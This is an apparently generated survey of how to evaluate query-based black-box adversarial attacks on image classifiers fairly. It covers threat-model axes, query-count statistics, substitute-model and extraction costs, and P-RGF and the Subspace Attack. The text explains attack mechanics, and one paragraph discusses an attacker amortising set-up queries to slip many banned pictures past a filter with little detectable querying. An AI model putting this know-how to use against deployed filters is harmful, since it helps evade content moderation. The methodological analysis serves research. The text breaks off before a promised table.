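# Fair comparison and threat-model assumptions in evaluating prior-guided black-box attacks

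## What prior-guided attacks are and what a comparison must hold fixed

A black-box attack tries to make an image classifier give a wrong answer when the attacker can send it images and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. The classifier under attack is the target model, and each image sent to it is a query. Queries can cost money, run into rate limits or arouse suspicion, so researchers rank attacks largely by how few queries they need. A prior-guided attack saves queries by combining the target's outputs with other information, usually from a surrogate model and sometimes from an attack program trained beforehand. A surrogate model is a second classifier that the attacker has full access to and uses to guess the target's weaknesses. An attack that uses only the target's outputs is called surrogate-free.

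Guidance requires resources that published query counts often leave out. An attacker with four surrogates, all trained on the same photographs as the target, will probably need fewer queries than an attacker with none, regardless of which has the better search method. A comparison of search methods should therefore give every attack the same surrogates, data, feedback and budgets. Together with the attacker's goal, these assumptions make up the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, has, is allowed to query and wants to achieve.

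### Adversarial examples, goals and feedback

A classifier receives an image as a list x of D numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The image's correct class is y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that the target misclassifies even though the change δ is small, meaning that some norm of δ stays within a limit ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few values may change a lot if the rest barely change.

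Researchers choose different limits. On ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of these experiments, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used an ℓ2 limit of 5. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) used √(0.001·D), where D is the number of input values, which comes to about 16 for an input with 270,000 values. An attack needs fewer queries when its limit is three times as large, whatever its other merits.

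An untargeted attack succeeds when the target predicts any class other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the target predicts one particular wrong class, which is much harder. For both, researchers normally start from images that the target classifies correctly. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that images the target already misclassifies would inflate the success rate.

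With score feedback, the target returns a score for every class. The attacker can turn the scores into a single number, for instance

L(x) = (highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the correct class),

which is negative while the answer is right and positive once it is wrong. Every query then shows whether the latest change helped, even if the answer has not changed yet. With label-only feedback the attacker learns just the winning class, so most small changes produce no visible effect. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, describe the usual way round this: begin with an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original while the wrong label holds. The difference in cost is large. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts it at dozens of queries for strong score-based attacks against thousands for label-only ones. Commercial services often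 fall between the two and return scores for only the few most likely classes.

A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target. The attacker takes a surrogate, computes the gradient of its loss (the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest), moves the image a short way along it, pulls the result back inside the norm limit, and repeats. The attacker then sends the finished image to the target, hoping that the two models share the weakness. They often do, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a transfer attack cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient doesn't work against the target. Prior-guided attacks use queries to make that adjustment.

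### Estimating a gradient, and biasing the estimate

An attacker with score feedback and no surrogate can still approximate the target's gradient. The most literal way is to nudge each value of the image up and down and record how L changes. That takes two queries per value, or some 540,000 for one gradient of an ImageNet input with 270,000 values. The usual remedy is to test a small number of random directions. The attacker draws q random vectors u_1 to u_q, takes a tiny step of size σ along each, and computes

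g = (1/q) Σ [(L(x + σu_i) − L(x))/σ] u_i.

The expression in square brackets is the slope of L along u_i. The sum gives a large weight to directions in which L rises steeply and reverses the sign of directions in which L falls. If the u_i are spread evenly over all directions, the errors cancel and g points, on average, along the true gradient. Its scale does not matter because attacks use only its direction. Each estimate takes q + 1 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate at each step. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes an estimator of this type as widely used.

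Any single gradient estimate is very poor. Under the error formula that Cheng and colleagues derive, q evenly spread directions in an input of D values recover a share q/(D + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. With their setting of 50 directions and an input of 270,000 values, that share is about 0.02%. The cosine similarity between estimate and gradient is then about 0.014, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Their version of the plain method still fooled Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 97.7% of images, with an average of 1,309 queries per success, or roughly 25 successive estimates.

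A surrogate lets the attacker choose better directions. Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. In P-RGF, the "prior-guided random gradient-free" method of Cheng and colleagues, each direction is a blend,

u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i,

where r_i is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the attacker trusts the surrogate. At λ = 0 the surrogate's gradient plays no part. At λ = 1 every direction is v itself, so the attacker can skip the queries and simply follow v. In between, each query tests the surrogate's suggestion together with a random correction.

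The best λ depends on the cosine similarity between v and the target's true gradient, which the attacker can estimate with a few extra queries. For 50 directions and 270,000 values, the formula sets λ to 1 once the similarity passes about 0.019. So a surrogate gradient almost at a right angle to the target's can be a better guide on its own than a blend that requires fifty queries. Because even a weakly aligned prior helps a lot in so many dimensions, the source of the prior matters a lot.

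Biased sampling is one design among several. The attack in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) steps along the surrogate's gradient and uses one query to check that L rose. If L fell, the attack tries the opposite direction. One variant uses a random-direction estimate only when both directions fail. Other attacks train a generator or an autoencoder beforehand and search among its possible outputs. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many of these methods depend either on surrogates that transfer well or on additional training.

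Square Attack, the standard surrogate-free baseline, does not estimate gradients. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted at random by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, resets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each channel, and sends the result to the target. The attack keeps the square if L rises and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, and shrink on a fixed schedule. Each trial uses one query. With ε at 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, Andriushchenko and colleagues recorded no failures on the classifier ResNet-50, with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. On another classifier, VGG-16, the median was 1 because the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.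 These results are from 2019 and apply to undefended models, but *Random Logit Scaling* still calls the attack very powerful and query-efficient in 2026.

### The four axes of Suya and colleagues

Square Attack and P-RGF both query the target and read its scores, and published tables often list such attacks side by side. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and classifies them along four axes, based on what the attacker has at the start rather than how the attack works.

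| Axis | Categories, from least to most | Square Attack | P-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | None; interactive | Interactive | Interactive |
| Feedback | Label only; scores of the top k classes; all scores | All scores | All scores |
| Quality of auxiliary data | No overlap with the target's data; partial; complete | No data, filed under "no overlap" | Complete, through the surrogate |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | Too little to train a useful model; enough | None | None beyond the ready-made surrogate |

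"Auxiliary data" means the images and labels that the attacker holds at the start. Its quality depends on how much its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data, so "complete overlap" covers both the actual training set and fresh samples from the same source. Suya and colleagues leave the threshold for "enough" data to the application, but suggest that data could count as enough if a surrogate trained on it would come within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy.

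Pretrained models fit this scheme awkwardly because an attacker who downloads one may hold no images yet still benefit from the million photographs used to train it. The survey treats such models as a sub-axis, recording the attacker's initial quantity of data as zero and setting the quality by the data that trained the downloaded model. Someone who downloads one ImageNet classifier to attack another therefore belongs in the row for complete overlap. That seems right, since the surrogate's usefulness comes from its training data, not from who trained it.

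In this classification, Square Attack and P-RGF fall in different rows, so a plain comparison of their query counts measures the effect of the surrogate as well as the method. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks under the same threat model and adapting older baselines to use whatever the new attack has. In their own re-tests, doing this overturned a published ranking. As of 2023, none of the attacks they surveyed assumed plentiful data with only partial overlap or none, although they consider that perhaps the most relevant case in practice, and only one was designed for top-k scores.

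### Five accounts to keep apart

Two attacks can fall in the same cell of the taxonomy and still use very different amounts of resources, because the axes do not fix quantities such as the number of surrogates the attacker runs. At least five such quantities need to be accounted for separately.

- Surrogate data. A comparison should state which images and labels trained the surrogates, and how far they overlap with the target's. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation, describes the surrogate in P-RGF as trained independently on the same data as the target. Outside a laboratory an attacker often cannot arrange that.

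- Number and kind of surrogates. Each additional surrogate offers another guess at the target's gradient and costs no queries until the attacker tests the guess. Kind matters too. Homogeneous surrogates come from the same architectural family as the target and heterogeneous ones from other families, and Ma and colleagues note that transfer attacks tend to do badly when the two structures differ a lot.

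- Set-up queries. These go to the target before the attack on any particular image begins, for instance to obtain labels for training a substitute model, a surrogate fitted to the target's own replies. How heavily they weigh depends on how many images the attacker goes on to attack.

- Per-image queries. Most papers report these, and the count should include the small overheads. P-RGF, for example, spends ten queries at every tenth step on estimating the length of the target's gradient. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, paid Google's image-recognition service $1.50 per thousand queries, so an attack that needed 400 would have cost them 60 cents an image.

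- Local computation. This covers training the surrogates, running them at every step and choosing what to send. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the query savings from surrogates do not account for the cost of training them, which is high at ImageNet scale. The objection is weaker when a suitable model is free to download, and stronger when the target does something unusual for which nobody has released a model.

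There is no single rate for converting between queries and local computing time. An attacker who faces a metered service will run hours of local computation to save a few hundred queries. Suya and colleagues describe the opposite situation, where the target runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, so queries are practically unlimited and local running time is the constraint that matters.

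### How query averages mislead

Even when the assumptions match, reported success rates need careful comparison because query caps differ between papers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within the perturbation limit and the query cap. An attempt that reaches the cap without succeeding counts as a failure. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes both limits in its definition of a score-based attack. A cap of 10,000 queries is common on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues used 2,000, and *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) allowed 20,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images.

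Average query counts are hard to compare because a failed attack has no natural query count. Suppose attack A fools the model on 60% of images, averaging 50 queries per success, and attack B fools it on all of them, averaging 400. If the average covers only successes, A looks eight times as efficient as B. If each failure is counted at a cap of 10,000 queries, A's average becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,030, and B looks about ten times as efficient as A.

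Both calculations are correct, but neither is a neutral summary. The success-only average favors an attack that fails on difficult images. The capped average depends on the cap the experimenter chose. With a cap of C queries, A's average is 30 + 0.4C, which exceeds 400 only when C is above 925. If B never needs more than 925 queries on any image, an experimenter could make either attack rank first by changing the cap.

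The median has a different defect. If failures are counted at a cap of 10,000 queries, the median becomes 10,000 whenever an attack succeeds on fewer than half the images. A drop from 51% to 49% success would therefore move the median from the query count of a successful attack to the cap. When an attack succeeds on more than half the images, the value assigned to failures does not affect the median. In the invented example, the median would probably favour A, because the 40% of A's runs that fail all lie above the midpoint.

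Published tables contain similar reversals. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack on Inception-v3, under an ℓ2 limit, with SimBA-DCT, which alters the image by one wave pattern at a time. Over successes only, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA-DCT's left out. On the images that every attack in the comparison fooled, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages over all images are roughly 3,970 for SimBA-DCT and 1,730 for Square Attack.

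Li and colleagues report average query counts both for successful attacks only and for all images, and warn that the success-only average "gives a false sense" for attacks with low success rates. In their ℓ∞ test on ResNet-50, the older attack Bandits averaged 409 queries per success and their own attack averaged 427. Over all images, counting each failure as 2,000 queries, Bandits averaged 648 and their attack 481, because Bandits succeeded on 84.9% of images and theirs on 96.6%.

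Different query caps also distort comparisons between papers. Bandits on Inception-v3 with an ℓ2 limit of 5 averaged 1,486 queries per success in the experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who set a cap of 10,000, and 701 in those of Li and colleagues, who set a cap of 2,000. The success rate was 90.2% with the higher cap and 55.9% with the lower one. Image samples and settings may account for part of the gap, but a lower cap also reduces the average by excluding the successes that need the most queries.

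Averaging over images that all the attacks fooled, as in the Inception-v3 comparison, removes the bias from unequal failures. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* similarly averages over the images its weakest baseline fooled, and calls this a fairer measure. On CIFAR-10, this increased its attack's reduction in queries relative to Bandits from 33% to 53%. However, the weakest attack in the table then determines which images count. If it is very weak, only easy images remain, and the comparison doesn't measure performance on hard ones. Adding a poor attack to the table can also change the figures for the others.

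A curve of success against queries avoids these choices. For each number n up to the cap, it shows the share of images that the attack has fooled within n queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) treats such curves as cumulative distribution functions of the number of queries needed. A failure only keeps the curve below 100%, so no query count has to be invented for it. Suppose that A always needs exactly 50 queries when it succeeds, and B always 400. A's curve jumps to 60% at 50 queries and stays there, while B's stays at zero until it jumps to 100% at 400. An attacker limited to 100 queries per image should use A, and one who is allowed 1,000 and wants to fool every image should use B. From the curves, though not from either average, one can also see that it may help to run A for 50 queries and then switch to B on the images where A failed. If B still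 needs 400 queries on those images, the combination fools every image with an average of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 450 = 210 queries.

Raising the query cap normally extends such a curve without changing the earlier part. Square Attack is a partial exception because its schedule for shrinking the squares scales with the cap, so its early results can change slightly.

Condensing the curve into one number makes the result depend on the cap again, just as the capped average does. Li and colleagues report the area under the curve, which equals the cap minus the capped average, up to rounding. For their attack on ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ limit, 2,000 − 481 gives 1,519, and they list 1,519.6.

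The horizontal axis of the usual curve counts only per-image queries, so it omits set-up queries, surrogates and local computing time. Including ten thousand set-up queries, spread over a hundred images, would move an attack's whole curve 100 queries to the right.

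## Substitute models fitted by querying the target

An attacker who has no surrogate can make one by copying the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They call their attack the first practical demonstration against a remotely hosted neural network by an attacker who knew neither its internals nor its training data. They made all their queries before attacking any particular image, so a per-image query count omits them.

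### The attack on MetaMind

The target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that offered automated training. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The resulting service returned only a label for each query. MetaMind estimated the classifier's accuracy at 94.97%.

The researchers then attacked it as outsiders, starting from one of two small sets of seed images. The first held 150 MNIST test digits, which the target was not trained on. The second held 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack did not depend on MNIST's test images resembling its training images.

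The seeds were too few to train a useful substitute, and adding images of random noise did not work when the researchers tried it. Instead they used the substitute itself to choose the queries. They asked the target to label the seeds, trained a small network F on the answers, and computed its Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how fast each class score changes with each pixel. For an image x that the target had labelled c, the next query was

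x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_c/∂x),

where F_c is the substitute's score for class c and λ is 0.1. Each pixel moves by a tenth of its range in whichever direction raises that score. The substitute's output varies quickly along such directions, so labels there should help it learn where the target's classes begin and end. The researchers sent the new images to the target, retrained the substitute on the enlarged set and repeated the process.

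Each round doubles the set, so s seeds and ρ rounds require s·2^ρ queries. Six rounds from 100 seeds take 6,400 queries. The paper gives only that figure for MetaMind, and readers can easily mistake it for the query count behind the higher success rate. That rate came from 150 seeds, which by the same formula needed 9,600 queries.

| Seeds | Set-up queries | Substitute's accuracy | Success rate on the target |
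|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The success rates come from a transfer attack. The researchers moved all 10,000 MNIST test images one step along the sign of the substitute's gradient, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range, and sent the results to the target. They included images that the target already misclassified. If MetaMind's accuracy estimate holds for the test images, these make up about 5% of the total and inflate the rates slightly.

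The substitutes copied the target poorly, but attacks built on them still worked. In a second test, on traffic signs, a substitute trained from 500 seeds was 60.12% accurate and two trained from 1,000 seeds were 71.42% accurate, but adversarial examples from the less accurate one transferred as well or better. By the doubling formula, the larger seed set required 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 images used to train the target, and the smaller set required 32,000. The substitutes also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seed count. Still, an attacker may not need to keep querying until the substitute is accurate.

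Papernot and colleagues also found a way to slow the doubling. After the first few rounds, they extended only a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round, which cut the queries needed for ten rounds with 100 seeds from 102,400 to 3,600. They tried a shorter version on digit classifiers hosted by Google and Amazon. Against Google's, a neural-network substitute fooled the target on 84.50% of images after 800 queries, 91.57% after 2,000 with the refinements, and 97.17% after 6,400 without them. Against Amazon's, a substitute using logistic regression, a much simpler model, fooled the target on 96.19% of images after 800 queries and 96.43% after 6,400. The extra 5,600 queries barely helped there, probably because Amazon's own model was also a logistic regression and so easy to copy.

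These were small images and simple classifiers by later standards. Suya and colleagues note that this kind of substitute training fails on complex image classification.

### Amortized cost and the break-even point

Once the MetaMind substitute was ready, making an adversarial image took no queries, and testing it took one. A table of per-image queries would rank this attack ahead of every attack that searches by querying. The 9,600 set-up queries average 0.96 per image over the 10,000 images, but an attacker with a single image would need all 9,600 for that image.

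Let S be the number of set-up queries, n the number of images attacked, and q the average per-image queries. The total is S + nq, and dividing by n gives the amortized cost:

S/n + q.

Now compare an attack that has no set-up and needs q0 queries per image with one that spends S first and then q1 per image. Their totals are equal when nq0 = S + nq1, which gives the break-even number of images:

n* = S/(q0 − q1).

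The set-up can reduce the total number of queries only if q1 is smaller than q0. Suppose the set-up takes S = 100,000 queries, after which the attack uses q1 = 200 queries per image, while its rival uses q0 = 1,000. The two attacks use the same total number of queries at 100,000/800 = 125 images. Over 1,000 images, the attack with set-up averages 100 + 200 = 300 queries per image, less than a third of its rival's 1,000. Over ten images, it averages 10,000 + 200 = 10,200, about ten times as many as its rival.

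The break-even point also depends heavily on the baseline. If a better attack without set-up needs 300 queries instead of 1,000, n* rises from 125 to 1,000. A weak baseline therefore makes set-up look worthwhile for far fewer images than a strong one would.

The comparison must account for unequal success rates. On MetaMind, the transfer attack failed on about 16% of images and had no second attempt. Suppose a label-only attack could fool any image with 2,000 queries, and the attacker uses it on the failures. Each image then takes one query to test the transferred version and, on average, another 315 for the label-only attack. With S at 9,600, the break-even point is 9,600/(2,000 − 316), or 5.7 images, so using the substitute reduces the total number of queries from the sixth image on. If the images on which transfer fails are also harder for the label-only attack, breaking even would take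 a few more images.

An attacker who wants to get thousands of banned pictures past a filter has good reason to spread the S set-up queries over all of them, since the set-up is done once and each further picture takes few queries. The attacker can also do the set-up weeks earlier, which leaves very few queries to notice during the attack itself. Someone with only one picture can't spread S over others, so an average over 1,000 test images is irrelevant to them. Even the attacker with thousands of pictures depends on the target staying the same, because a provider that replaces its model may force the attacker to repeat the set-up.

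Researchers choose the number of images in an experiment to get a reliable estimate of the success rate, and this number has little to do with how many images an attacker would want to use. Reporting S and q separately is safer because readers can then use their own n.

### Millions of queries for a copy without data

Papernot and colleagues needed a few real images to start, but data-free extraction needs none. A generator network turns random noise into images, the target labels them, and a clone network learns from the labels. The generator then learns to produce images that improve the clone more. Early versions used many extra queries to estimate how to adjust the generator. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) trained two clones and rewarded the generator for images on which they disagreed, which the attacker can measure without querying the target. It reported matching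 the best earlier accuracy with up to 64.95% fewer queries.

Suya and colleagues report that DisGUIDE used at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10. They describe it as model inversion, which means recovering training data, although its purpose is to copy the model. The figure is correct as a lower bound, but the published results took more queries. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, gives DisGUIDE's CIFAR-10 budgets as 20 million queries with score feedback and 8 million with labels only. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists the same two figures.

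Almost no attacker could break even if extraction takes 20 million queries. Suppose that the clone let the attacker handle every later image without querying the target, and that a surrogate-free attack with score feedback needed 200 queries per image. Break-even would be 100,000 images, more than the 60,000 in the whole of CIFAR-10. Extraction compares better with labels only, since S falls to 8 million and the surrogate-free attack might need 2,000 queries per image. Break-even is then 4,000 images, or 2,000 if one accepts the 4 million figure as stated. *DisGUIDE* estimates that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000. At the $1.50 per thousand that Li and colleagues paid Google, they would cost $30,000.

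Suya and colleagues write that an attacker has to run extraction only once and can reuse the result, but that the query requirements can be unrealistic for anyone with limited resources.

Smaller budgets have so far produced weak clones. In the *CaBaGE* experiments, when the target returned scores, the new method needed 16.04 million queries to match the accuracy DisGUIDE reached with 20 million. When the target returned only labels, the method needed 6.32 million instead of 8 million. With 250,000 label-only queries, its clones of two CIFAR-10 classifiers were 26% and 33% accurate, where guessing would give 10%.

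The same researchers found a large counting error in IDEAL, an earlier extraction attack meant for small query budgets. Its code sent the target several altered versions of each image, but the paper counted them as one query. On the CIFAR datasets, the true number of queries was 162 times the reported number, so a nominal budget of 250,000 meant about 40 million. When Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues held IDEAL to its stated budget, its copy of a ResNet-34 was only 20.4% accurate.

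### What the queries buy

Oliynyk and colleagues tested how many of these queries are necessary. They tried 180 combinations of substitute architecture, attacker's images, query budget and selection method on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The targets returned only labels, and no attack used more than 45,000 queries. They measured fidelity, the share of test images on which the substitute gives the same label as the target, right or wrong.

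Matching the target's architecture mattered less than earlier work had suggested. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and the attacker made 1,000 queries with real CIFAR-10 images, a smaller ResNet-18 substitute reached 82.50% fidelity and a ResNet-34 substitute reached 78.74%. At 45,000 queries the two were level. It mattered more whether the substitute had enough capacity for the attacker's data.

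The quality of the images had a much larger effect. With ResNet-18 as the substitute, 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images produced higher fidelity than 45,000 artificial ones, which reached 77.28%. The target's accuracy, which earlier studies had overlooked, also limited fidelity. A ResNet-34 substitute reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes, so a more accurate target is easier to copy faithfully.

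In the data-free case, Oliynyk and colleagues obtained a substitute that was 78.51% accurate using 10,000 queries, chosen for how much the substitute should learn from each. DisGUIDE had reached 87.93%, about nine points higher, but with 8 million label-only queries, 800 times as many.

But their attacker also benefited from models already trained on outside data, whereas DisGUIDE's generator and clones started from random weights. The artificial images came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of pictures, and the substitute had already been trained on ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues' results suggest how much this helped. With 10,000 artificial images chosen at random, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 73.40% fidelity, while a small network trained from scratch reached only 43.49%. The networks also differ in size, but on real images the gap between them was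 ten points rather than thirty. Some of the saving in queries therefore came from using other people's data. Surrogates trained without querying the target, such as the ready-made ones in P-RGF, take this further and reduce S to zero.

Oliynyk and colleagues also show that unequal budgets can reverse a finding. Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that unrelated photographs can train a better copy than photographs of the right kind of object. On CIFAR-10, the unrelated photographs gave 94% accuracy against 90%, but with 3.4 million queries against 269,000. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only within groups that share a similar budget, type of data and form of feedback. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) have since built a framework for such comparisons around the threat model in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They know of no earlier work on how to evaluate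 model stealing.

Extraction papers also mostly measure the wrong thing for adversarial attacks. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), for instance, ranks a newer method above DisGUIDE by 3.42% on CIFAR-10, based on the copy's accuracy when the query budget runs out. An attacker needs to know q1, the number of queries each image still requires once the copy exists, and accuracy does not determine it. Adversarial examples made on the 67% accurate MetaMind substitute fooled its target on 78.72% of images. When Oliynyk and colleagues made adversarial examples on their far more accurate CIFAR-10 copies, between 0% and 16% transferred. They suspect that their method, which looks for very small changes, made changes too small to transfer. Until someone tests such copies under the usual perturbation limits, the break-even formula has no reliable q1 for them.

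Attackers without real data may also find it hard to know when to stop querying the target. In one run with 10,000 artificial images, the substitute scored 95% on the attacker's held-out artificial images but 74% on real ones.

### A new substitute for every image

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a new substitute for each image they attack. They select the 299 images closest to it from a pool of 10,000 held-out images, query the target for their labels, and train a ResNet-18 on these labelled images and the attacked image. They then attack this substitute and send the resulting image to the target. If the attack fails, they add that image and its label to the training set, shrink the search region, retrain and try again.

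The fitting queries count toward the cap that the attack shares with its baselines. The published algorithm subtracts 300 queries from the cap before the first attempt, so under the usual cap of 500 it has 200 left for testing candidates. The baselines can exceed the cap because the experimenters let them finish the step during which they pass it. One baseline, GeoDA, averaged 604 queries in a test capped at 500.

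Two results do not fit this accounting. Chistyakova and Pautov capped queries at 300 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and fitting the substitute alone would have used all of them. Yet they report success on every image with an average of 291 queries, both with scores and with labels only. Either the fitting set was smaller in these two tests or some of its queries were not counted. The other six tests averaged about 489 queries under a cap of 500, which is consistent with the algorithm.

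The attacks have the same query cap but differ in other assumptions. Only Contract And Conquer gets the 10,000 held-out images, which come from the same dataset as the attacked images. It also needs far more local computation, because it tests candidates in batches of ten, so 200 remaining queries allow about 20 rounds for a single image, each with 100 passes of training. Its largest advantage in success rate came on ImageNet against ViT-B, a transformer-based classifier. With score feedback, it fooled the target on all 100 images, compared with 26% for Square Attack. In the same comparison on a ResNet-50, the rates were 100% and 98%. The experiment does not show how much of the ViT-B gap comes from the extra images and computation.

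Chistyakova and Pautov put more weight on how close the adversarial images are to the originals. The comparison with Square Attack is uneven on this measure, because Square Attack sets its changes to the full limit by design, while Contract And Conquer uses leftover queries to look for a smaller change. GeoDA is a better comparison because it is also designed to reduce the change. In the label-only setting, GeoDA's average ℓ∞ change for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 0.180, against 0.153 for Contract And Conquer. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the two were almost equal, at 0.071 and 0.070.

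The attack also has a proof that it succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. In the proof, successive candidates are forced closer together until a substitute that confidently fits the target's label for the previous candidate must give the new one the same label. Since the new candidate fools the substitute, that label is wrong, so the previous candidate had already fooled the target. The proof requires a substitute that fits all its training labels with some confidence, changes no faster than a known rate, and can still be fooled in the shrinking region.

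The proof does not guarantee success within 500 queries. The distance bound shrinks by only 1% per round, so making it ten times smaller takes about 230 rounds. Only 200 queries are left after fitting, which is too few even at one candidate per round. The high success rates are therefore experimental results, and the guarantee may have contributed nothing to them.

This attack fits a new substitute for each image, so it suits an attacker who has only one. Every image needs another 300 fitting queries, so the average per image never falls. An attacker with more images could have the target label one pool of 10,000 images once, then draw each attacked image's 299 neighbours from that pool. With S = 10,000 and 299 queries saved per image, break-even is at 33.4 images, so the pool would save queries overall from the 34th image onward. Over the 100 images in each of Chistyakova and Pautov's tests,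 it would have replaced 29,900 labelling queries with 10,000.

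## P-RGF and the Subspace Attack: where the surrogate's training data came from

An attacker who already has a surrogate needs no set-up queries. P-RGF and the Subspace Attack, both from 2019, assume such an attacker and use surrogate gradients to choose which directions to test on the target. P-RGF used a ready-made ImageNet classifier as its surrogate, while the Subspace Attack trained its own surrogates on images that the target had never seen.

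### P-RGF with a ready-made surrogate

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet validation images against the classifiers Inception-v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The guiding gradient always came from one surrogate, ResNet-152. In the main text, they name this model but not its training data, which *Back in Black* describes as the same as the target's.

The most informative baseline is RGF, which is the same attack with purely random directions instead of a blend. Cheng and colleagues also tried a form of guidance that needs no surrogate. Neighbouring pixels often affect the classifier in similar ways, so this version draws its directions on a coarse 50 × 50 grid and enlarges them to the size of the image. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack.

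| Target | RGF | P-RGF | RGF, coarse grid | P-RGF, coarse grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

Every success rate was at least 97.7%, so unequal failures hardly distort these averages. Adding the surrogate cut queries by 43% to 61% for plain RGF, but by only 29% to 46% for the coarse-grid version. On VGG-16, the grid alone did almost as well as the surrogate alone. The surrogate therefore looks more valuable when the baseline doesn't use information available to any attacker. The largest reduction was on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same architectural family as the surrogate.

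Because the surrogate never changed, these results can't show how P-RGF performs with a worse one. Its formula partly answers this, because λ becomes zero and P-RGF turns into RGF if the cosine similarity between the two gradients falls below about 0.0019, roughly what a random direction would achieve. Checking the surrogate adds about two queries to the roughly fifty used per step. With a useless surrogate, P-RGF should therefore need around 4% more queries than RGF, provided the similarity estimate is good enough.

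A fixed λ removes that protection. With λ fixed at 0.5, the success rate on Inception-v3 was 96.5%, slightly below RGF's 97.7%. Cheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate's gradient becomes less aligned with the target's as the attack proceeds, so the surrogate helps most in the early steps.

### The Subspace Attack with home-made surrogates

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) uses several surrogates, which it calls reference models. The attack keeps a running estimate g of the target's gradient. At each step it picks one reference model at random and computes the gradient u of that model's loss at the current image. It then queries the target twice, once after a small move along g + τu and once after a small move along g − τu, where τ is a fixed step size. If the loss is higher in the first case, the attack adds some of u to g; otherwise it subtracts some. It then moves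 every pixel a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of g.

The Subspace Attack can search only along directions that its reference models supply, so it fails if none of them suits the target, whereas P-RGF can always fall back on random directions. To get more directions from each model, Yan and colleagues use dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal units before computing the gradient. The share starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step to a maximum of 50%.

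For CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues trained five reference models from scratch on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected as a new test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The target models had 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, they trained three ResNets on 75,000 images, 30,000 from a similar auxiliary collection and 45,000 from ImageNet's own validation set of 50,000. They attacked images drawn from the remaining 5,000 in the validation set.

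The reference models shared no training images with the targets, but their training data covered the same classes and came from very nearly the same distribution. The abstract calls this training set "small and inadequate". It is hard to judge how inadequate it was, because the preprint gives error rates for all six main targets but none for the reference models.

The main baseline, Bandits-TD, is a version of Bandits and has no surrogate. The Subspace Attack uses the same update rule but takes its directions from reference models, so the comparison is a fairly good measure of what those models contribute. The Subspace Attack reduced average queries per success by 33% to 57% in untargeted attacks on the six targets, but by only 13% to 28% in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

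Yan and colleagues then varied the training data of the reference models while attacking one CIFAR-10 target, a wide residual network. The last column below includes failed attacks, each counted as 10,000 queries, the maximum allowed.

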